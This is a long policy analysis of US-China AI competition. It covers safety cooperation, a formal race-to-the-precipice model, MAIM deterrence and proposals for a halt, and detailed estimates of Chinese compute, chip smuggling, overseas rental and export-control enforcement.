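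Some proponents of including China would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety. They think joint safety research could succeed even if all other cooperation fails, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too.

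### What China could do with a seat

Many international bodies decide by consensus, so a single member can block a text or severely weaken it in negotiations. China would have reasons to bargain hard, for example over wording that would let governments treat political criticism as a safety problem. Other voting rules, such as weighted votes or reserved seats, reduce this danger. However, Trager and colleagues warn that powerful states may not join a body unless it gives them extra influence.

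Giving China a seat could also lend legitimacy to its censorship, as sceptics fear. But the G7 can no longer prevent much of this by keeping China out, because China already takes part in the UN's work on AI and has founded WAICO.

The fear that China would learn sensitive methods applies mainly to inspections. An inspector who checks whether a model is safe may also learn how the developer built it. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to discover technological secrets. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that each country's regulator inspect its own companies and that the international body check only the regulators.

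Secrecy is useful only if the rival cannot get the same thing another way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this for the release of open-weight models. In its baseline, a sophisticated adversary denied a model has a 61 per cent chance of finding an adequate substitute within a year. The rate behind this figure was assumed rather than measured, and finished models are easier to replace than unpublished research. Still, if Chinese developers already learn from American models through distillation, as Anthropic alleges, a safety meeting would probably teach them little more. But safety methods can be valuable in themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it on the ratings, makes a model easier to control and a better product.

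China might also sign an agreement and secretly break it. If it exceeded agreed limits on training runs, the countries that complied would lose ground. How well rivals could detect this is largely a technical question about chips and data centres.

The risks of dilution, spying and cheating depend on what an agreement requires. A channel for discussing accidents reveals few secrets, and neither side gains a lead by ignoring it. A treaty that limits training could fail through any of the three. The case for leaving China out is therefore much stronger for binding limits than for talks about accidents, but China's absence would also matter most for binding limits.

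Supporters of a club of like-minded states also argue that it can reach agreement faster. Trager and colleagues want a worldwide system, but they recommend that governments consider starting with a small group and expanding it. Once a small group exists, a reluctant country can no longer prevent an agreement by refusing to join, so it gains less by holding out. The drawback is that the founders write the rules, and China already objects to "exclusive groups" in AI.

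### The Soviet Union and nuclear inspections

The United States has worked with its main adversary on a dangerous technology before. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) traces the international system for nuclear safety and non-proliferation to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, with the Soviet Union among its founding members. Its board has seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so neither superpower had to worry about losing its seat in a vote.

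Trager and colleagues attribute much of the IAEA's success to the nuclear powers' shared interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The agency mainly inspected countries without nuclear weapons, while the two superpowers went on enlarging their own arsenals. The IAEA therefore shows that adversaries can cooperate to restrain third parties, but it is weak evidence that they would use such a body to restrain themselves.

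Washington and Beijing both have an interest in keeping terrorists and other small groups from using AI to cause a catastrophe. An agreement to prevent this would resemble the IAEA more closely than an agreement to slow the two countries' own AI development would, but it would be harder to reach than the nuclear agreement was. Open-weight models could give small groups this ability, and Xi encourages Chinese companies to publish them. AI chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe acknowledges, so restricting them would disrupt more legitimate activity.

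### A model of safety in a race

Supporters of export controls say that a longer lead gives the United States time to work on safety. Supporters of including China in safety agreements reply that hostility makes both sides take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both effects.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

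A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between the teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The paper gives the leader's level of safety as Δ/*e* without showing the algebra, which is short:

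1. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then succeeds with about that probability, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ.
3. It has no reason to cut its safety as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the hostility between the teams, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the hostility. If it takes more precautions than this, the second team gains by cutting corners to overtake it.

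With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can sustain a safety level of 0.4. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether the leader wins, with a 0.4 chance of a success that the second team values at half, or the second team wins at a safety level of 0.2. The table shows how controls and diplomacy could change this. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured lead or hostility on this scale.

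| Situation | Lead | Hostility | Sustainable safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Controls raise the lead and hostility | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Controls raise only the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Diplomacy lowers only hostility | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 40% |

In this model, controls improve safety if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase hostility. Here they increase the lead by half, so they help as long as hostility stays below 0.75. A government could also pursue both a longer lead and less hostility by keeping its controls while negotiating, provided the controls do not ruin the negotiations.

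### Where the model fails

The lead in the formula is the leader's distance from the second team, which may well be another American company. Armstrong and colleagues assume equal hostility between all teams, but the formula can be applied to each rival separately, and the leader's safety can't exceed the lowest result. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with a hostility of 0.2, which allows a safety of 0.5. A Chinese rival that is 0.3 behind with a hostility of 0.9 allows only 0.33, so it limits the leader more despite being further behind. If the Chinese rival's hostility fell to 0.5, it would allow 0.6. The American rival would then set the limit, and a longer lead over China would not increase safety.

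The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI systems need some safety to be effective in the real world. For instance, a company cannot sell an AI agent that regularly deletes customers' files. This gives all teams a reason to take some precautions, but probably not against rare disasters that customers never see.

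The arguments for strict controls and for an urgent agreement also assume that the first country to build powerful AI wins the contest. If AI changes national power over decades, as Jeffrey Ding expects, a country would lose much less by coming second. Governments would then have less reason to take risks, and both arguments would be weaker.

In the model, telling a rival how advanced one's AI is can either reduce or increase the danger. For two teams with a hostility of 0.5 and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance is 56 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both. Governments know a good deal about their own country's AI, so sharing information would help in this example. But if capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that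 skill matters more than risk-taking, sharing raises the chance of disaster from 19 to 23 per cent.

Contact that builds trust, by contrast, lowers hostility, which always helps in the model. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust.

Finally, each team in the model decides on its own how many precautions to take. The paper suggests that teams with better relations could agree to take more than they would in a race. Its results are a baseline that an agreement should improve on, so they do not show that agreement is impossible.

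### Clubs with conditions of entry

A conditional club would start with a few countries and admit any other that accepted its rules. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries instead of companies. Their main example is aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines but leaves enforcement to national authorities. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country that ignores the standards risks losing access to the largest markets.

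In the AI version, a certified country would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for a model, a hundredth of the figure in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, and about 1,000 chips for a data centre. Members would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. Certification could also require a country to impose these trade restrictions. A violator would be punished by default unless members acted together to prevent it, whereas under most treaties governments have to muster the will to punish.

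O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes a similar bargain based on chips. Members would regulate the most dangerous AI systems at home, share the benefits of safe ones, especially with poorer countries, and keep outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could cut off a member that broke the rules. However, a country could take the chips and models it received and then leave.

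These clubs give China little reason to join. The United States already denies it the best chips, so threatening to withhold them has little force unless compliance would restore access. Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. China could therefore accept the club's standards and still not get the chips.

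Supporters of the clubs can reply that they would make AI safer among their members even if China stayed out, and that access to rich markets has some value to Chinese companies. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker for open-weight models, which users download without any importer. To attract China, the club would probably have to offer it chips, perhaps in limited numbers or with built-in restrictions on their use, and supporters of denial want to avoid that.

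O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. He concedes that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, the club would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". Starting the club without China would therefore work best while China still depends on foreign technology. He also expected the club to compete with Chinese technological aid that came with fewer conditions. WAICO now offers some of this aid.

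### Deterrence without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a scheme in 2025 that does not require China to sign an agreement. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They expect any great power to threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build a superintelligence that could dominate it. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

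Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a government would begin with covert steps, such as spoiling a training run, and could go on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the main line that a rival must not cross is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems develop their own successors without human help. MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded, unlike nuclear deterrence, which works through the threat of retaliation after an attack.

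*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argues that rivals could not see when someone crossed this line, because AI takes over research gradually and a model trained for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with the clear line of a nuclear attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, also warns that watching a rival's progress is harder than those who proposed the scheme admit.

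MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier copy. Even the successful Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A rival might have to threaten a wider war to deter a government that expects to gain world dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, adds that developers could protect their projects so well against cyberattacks and other sabotage that rivals could stop them only with missiles.

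Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that governments would consider sabotage with or without their scheme. They say most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also don't think deterrence needs an exact threshold. They note that the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

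This comparison only partly answers the objection, because a rival might not notice when an AI company stopped needing its researchers, whereas the whole world would notice if the American grid failed. The claim that the danger exists anyway is more convincing. The United States already uses export controls to slow Chinese AI without Beijing's consent, and MIRI mentions them as the only such measure now visible.

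MAIM can begin without a treaty, but its supporters still want to include China. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend talks about red lines and inspections, because a government that misjudges its rival's progress may attack too early. They expect the threat of sabotage to make both sides more willing to accept such measures. MIRI finds this circular because a government needs to see a violation before it can make a credible threat, but it would get the inspections only through a successful threat.

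### A joint halt

MIRI would prefer governments to stop the development of advanced AI altogether. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, called for an international moratorium that signatories would be willing to enforce with airstrikes on outsiders' data centres. A halt depends on including China more than the other designs do, because if only the United States and its allies stopped, Chinese developers could continue and overtake them.

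Rendall and colleagues doubt that a halt could last. Governments might not accept the monitoring it requires, and in the long run better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. MIRI would address the monitoring problem by setting the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Factories and large data centres are easier to find than a change in how a company does research. But countries would also have to delay some of AI's benefits.

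An early line would also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need chips for their experiments. This would delay the problem, perhaps by many years, but not remove it.

A harder obstacle is that both governments may be unwilling to stop where they are. President Trump opposes slowing down while the United States is ahead, and Beijing would have to accept second place for as long as a halt lasted. Each would also need to believe that the other had stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations.

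Chip controls could make a halt easier or harder. As long as nearly all advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, the United States and its allies can limit the supply and count much of what they sell. If the controls lead China to build a large chip industry of its own, a halt would also require Beijing to let inspectors into Chinese factories.

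## How much computing power China has, and where it comes from

Estimates of the compute available to Chinese developers in 2026 range from 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) to about 6 million. The later estimates are higher, partly because China's supply grew quickly during the year. All the estimates depend on guesses about smuggling and overseas rental, for which no official figures exist. Supporters of strict controls say these two sources explain much of China's success in keeping its models close to American ones.

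### Counting chips by source

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria added up four sources of compute in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
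| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. Nearly half of it comes from about 1.5 million H20s. Each is counted as 0.15 of an H100, which understates how useful it is for inference. Zakaria left out the H200 because no orders had yet gone through.

Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute, with 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, was a distant second, with the equivalent of 70,500 Nvidia H100s. Company reports give a fair idea of the number of chips, but Zakaria considers it an open question whether they reach their advertised speed. Measured by advertised speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

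Rented computing power was the hardest to estimate. Zakaria listed overseas data centres that appear to serve Chinese companies, the largest of which is a cluster that ByteDance uses at an Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. He gave each a range of possible sizes and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered sites. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain number, adds them up, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a range of totals. He also asked the four main American cloud companies how much they rent to Chinese customers, but none would tell him.

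In a companion article in ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino checked the total by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. He says this method is less precise than counting chips and takes much more guessing, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

Chinese government figures are a better check. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) at the end of 2025. If these are 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, or half as many if they are 8-bit. ChinaTalk's three sources inside China add up to 1.8 million.

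### Why the totals differ

China's computing power reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, 146 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An October report by the Institute for Progress, summarised by ServerNews, put China's total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, including rented chips. About 1 million of these were abroad. According to Mint, the institute attributed 24 per cent of the total to remote access and 22 per cent to smuggling.

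ChinaTalk's November article, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, estimates that rented chips supply roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, or about a fifth of China's compute, which implies a total near 6 million. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third. Its estimate of rented compute barely changed between the two articles, but its estimate of China's other compute roughly tripled.

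The April figure for rented computing power was probably too high. Data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. If Chinese companies had already been renting a million H100e, they should have been renting about 1.7 million by November.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a different estimate because it counts chips by location, using customs records and domestic production. It finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. A chip in Johor counts as Malaysian even if only ByteDance uses it. ChinaTalk's April figures are fairly close to this. They put 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9 per cent of a world total of 20 million, and including rented chips raised China's share to 14 per cent.

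Epoch's shares imply that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. They cover all AI chips in each country, including those used for inference. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress also uses 16, but for training compute.

*Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German investor site's account of the institute's work, gives a much lower total. It says China will have the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, with 23 per cent of its supply abroad. That would be only 390,000 rented H100s, well below what Johor and Batam added in ten months, so the figure of 4.6 million is more plausible.

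The amount rented could also be larger than these totals assume. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) argues that even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be boosting China's AI compute by more than 60 per cent, whereas the Institute for Progress figures imply about 30 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a small part of their capacity would add a lot to China's supply.

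### Estimating what nobody declares

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of chip smuggling, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and one based on chips reaching users in China.

To estimate how much computing power was diverted to China, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. The cases involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of this computing power. Because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, Epoch discounts each case and then takes off about a fifth for errors in reporting.

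To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch assumes that journalists and investigators find about 25 per cent of diverted compute, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives the upper limit as 60). The assumption draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are about 25 and 33 per cent respectively. Epoch expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

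A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this rate:

1. Suppose that three quarters of the alleged Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China. That is about 190,000 H100e.
2. Taking off a fifth for errors in reporting leaves about 150,000.
3. If this is 25 per cent of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000. At a detection rate of 10 per cent it is 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it is 190,000.

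Epoch's full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simple version produces almost the same range, so better evidence about individual cases would not narrow the estimate much.

The resale estimate is based on dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 for 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It raises the upper limit for the months of the H20 ban in 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips. It also adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The total is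 about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two estimates gives 660,000 H100e up to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either of the originals because Epoch averages random draws from both, and a low draw from one often offsets a high draw from the other. This method treats the errors in the two estimates as independent, but both estimates depend on what reporters happened to find and include some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

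ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is not independent of Epoch's, because both draw on the same study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk takes its number for 2024 from the study, and Epoch modelled the resale market on it. About half of the difference between the two estimates comes from the number of chips, which Epoch puts at 466,000 and ChinaTalk at 378,000. The rest comes from the type of chip, because Epoch assumes smugglers moved more Nvidia Blackwell chips in 2025, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e.

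Trade statistics provide separate evidence that chip smuggling into China is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

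In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to Reuters. Prosecutors say the servers went to an intermediary company that passed them on. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025, but also alleges that most of the servers the intermediary ordered went there through brokers. Epoch therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion as diverted to China.

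Mint reports that in December 2025, in what appears to be the same case, an American export-control officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to the indictment, the officer saw dummy servers bearing stickers peeled from the real ones. The case is continuing, so these remain allegations.

The evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to China is weaker. A Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or somewhere the inventory missed. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

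ChinaTalk reports that the American investigation of Megaspeed is criminal. According to Reuters, Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Entity List decision of November 2026 prevents further shipments but doesn't establish where the earlier chips went.

Defendants have admitted to much less smuggling than is alleged. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China in the case of a company called Hao Global, based on a plea deal. That is less than 1 per cent of the alleged total. We would expect proven smuggling to be low because prosecutions take years, but claims that smugglers supply a fifth or a third of China's compute are based mainly on inference.

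### Licensed chips that mostly did not arrive

China could also have obtained a large amount of compute legally in 2026. BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for export between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. If all of them had been delivered, they would have added roughly a million H100 equivalents, nearly as much compute as China rents abroad.

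Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The department replied that its 2026 rule had added significant national security requirements.

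Few of these chips had reached their buyers by the summer. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, notes that the data still list approved orders as "not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October suggest that deliveries increased later. That sum would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, about a ninth of the number approved, at roughly $25,000 each, the price of an H100 in two of Epoch's smuggling cases. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments.

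China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to help its own chip companies, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Many H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in to ease a shortage.

BIS was stricter about Chinese data centres in other countries. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without a decision. That left rental as the main legal way for Chinese companies to use American chips in Southeast Asia.

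### How much the November rule could remove

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that many Chinese customers had reserved computing capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts lasting five to seven years. The November rule now requires a licence to rent all but small amounts of this capacity. The table shows how much computing power China would lose if the rule stopped half of these rentals and Chinese companies found no replacement. ChinaTalk's November totals are calculated from the shares it gives.

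| Estimate | Total (million H100e) | Rented share | Loss if half stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April | 2.8 | 37% | 18% |
| Institute for Progress, October | 4.6 | 24% | 12% |
| ChinaTalk, November | about 6 | 20% | 10% |
| ChinaTalk, November, large clusters only | about 3.6 | 33% | 17% |

In each case the loss is 500,000 to 600,000 H100e. The last row is the most relevant to advanced models, because it includes only clusters large enough to train them. Most rented chips are in such clusters, while many Chinese-made chips are in smaller ones.

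There is now evidence that Chinese developers train models on chips they cannot legally import. According to ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The analysis doesn't show whether the developers rented the chips or smuggled them. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data abroad. Distance from China should matter little, though, because the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another inside the same data centre. One reader argued that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle.

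The rule probably affects the growth of China's computing power more than the computing power it already has. ServerNews reports an Institute for Progress forecast that China's rented compute will rise from 1 million H100 equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and its total compute from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. The total would instead reach 7 million, a fifth less, if the rule held rental at its present level, and 6 million if it ended rental altogether. According to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, the institute's Tim Fist expects the rule to cut growth in 2027 by about half, which is between these two cases.

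ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 per cent of rented compute that the rule stops would set back China's compute in large clusters by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title therefore correspond to stopping roughly half of rented compute. Chinese models could be delayed by less, since their developers can still learn from American models through distillation.

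The rule's effect will depend partly on its exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance. A data centre that ranks videos can use the same chips to train a language model, and BIS would have to find out which it was doing. McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption would leave a very large loophole.

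Chinese companies can also look for compute elsewhere. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, and Hindustan Times cites a consultant who thinks middlemen may rent chips in Japan or Kazakhstan. People in the industry told Mint that some small operators in Southeast Asia with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. If they did, China would keep the compute, and the United States would know less about where it was.

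Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they get priority access to the best Chinese ones. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have less to fall back on. US curbs on overseas computing will also affect these companies differently. Paul Triolo says in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres.

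When a Chinese customer stops renting chips, other companies can rent them, so some of that computing power may go to American companies. Bloomberg has already reported spare capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance, told Mint that it wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its customers by mid-2027. Before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

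### Who will enforce it

The Commerce Department is responsible for enforcing the rule, but it needs cooperation from Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. Huang stepped down in November over his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive at the centre of the spying allegations, and returned 11 days later. ChinaTalk argues that President Trump's support for his return makes it uncertain whether Commerce will enforce the rule. Mint predicts that the scandal will make enforcement more likely, because Congress is now watching closely.

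Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled. He said Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, which build them into machines and sell those on, and that no company could stop the smuggling alone.

The US government had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 to check what happens to those machines, according to Mint. There should be 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. Southeast Asia has had one officer, based in Singapore, although companies have spent more than $30 billion on data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours. The Commerce Department is adding officers in Malaysia and Thailand.

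## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Jensen Huang says the controls gave Chinese chip companies the energy and government support to develop faster. Testing this claim requires comparing China's chip industry today with what it would have been if the United States had never imposed the controls. Growth since 2022 does not show whether the controls sped up the industry, because it might have grown just as fast with free access to foreign machines and memory.

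Beijing wanted its own AI chips long before the October 2022 controls. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, point to a 2017 government plan that named hardware as one of China's weak points in AI. Huawei released its first Ascend chip for data centres in 2019. But few customers wanted Chinese chips, and Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market before the controls. Blablová and Rahman's data cover 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90 per cent of which were trained on Western hardware.

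### Which Chinese companies a control helps

A ban on Nvidia's best chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, while a ban on chipmaking machines or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that Huawei has gained market share, but that Chinese chipmakers have struggled to match American products, partly because they cannot buy the best equipment.

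The controls on memory and machines also help Chinese companies that make substitutes, though they hurt those that need the foreign products. Without the memory ban, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would have to compete with Samsung to sell HBM to Huawei. The limits on machines hurt SMIC and CXMT but create customers for Chinese toolmakers such as SiCarrier. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Huawei created SiCarrier to copy foreign tools, and the company has raised $2.8 billion.

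For AI chips, the handicap currently matters more, because Huawei has more customers than it can supply. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, citing scarce components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Chinese customers have also ordered more than six million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker workstation card that they can still buy. One source told Reuters that Nvidia might deliver only 5 to 10 per cent of the quantities requested. When supply is this short, extra demand raises Huawei's prices and profits, which can pay for research, but it leads to few additional chips.

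Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, but the price rise a year later suggests they had not.

### What Huawei makes, and with whose parts

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing speed, so their total computing power would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, it would be 6 per cent.

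Much of this output still depends on foreign memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The stockpile dates from late 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped seven million in the month between the announcement of the memory control and the deadline for full compliance. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

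Huawei also relied on foreign logic dies. The Chinese company Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC on Huawei's behalf, in violation of the controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies this way. Each 910C contains two dies, so that would be enough for about 1.4 million chips, before losses in assembly. Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascends of all types in 2024 and 2025. Its growth in those years is therefore poor evidence that the controls had strengthened Chinese factories.

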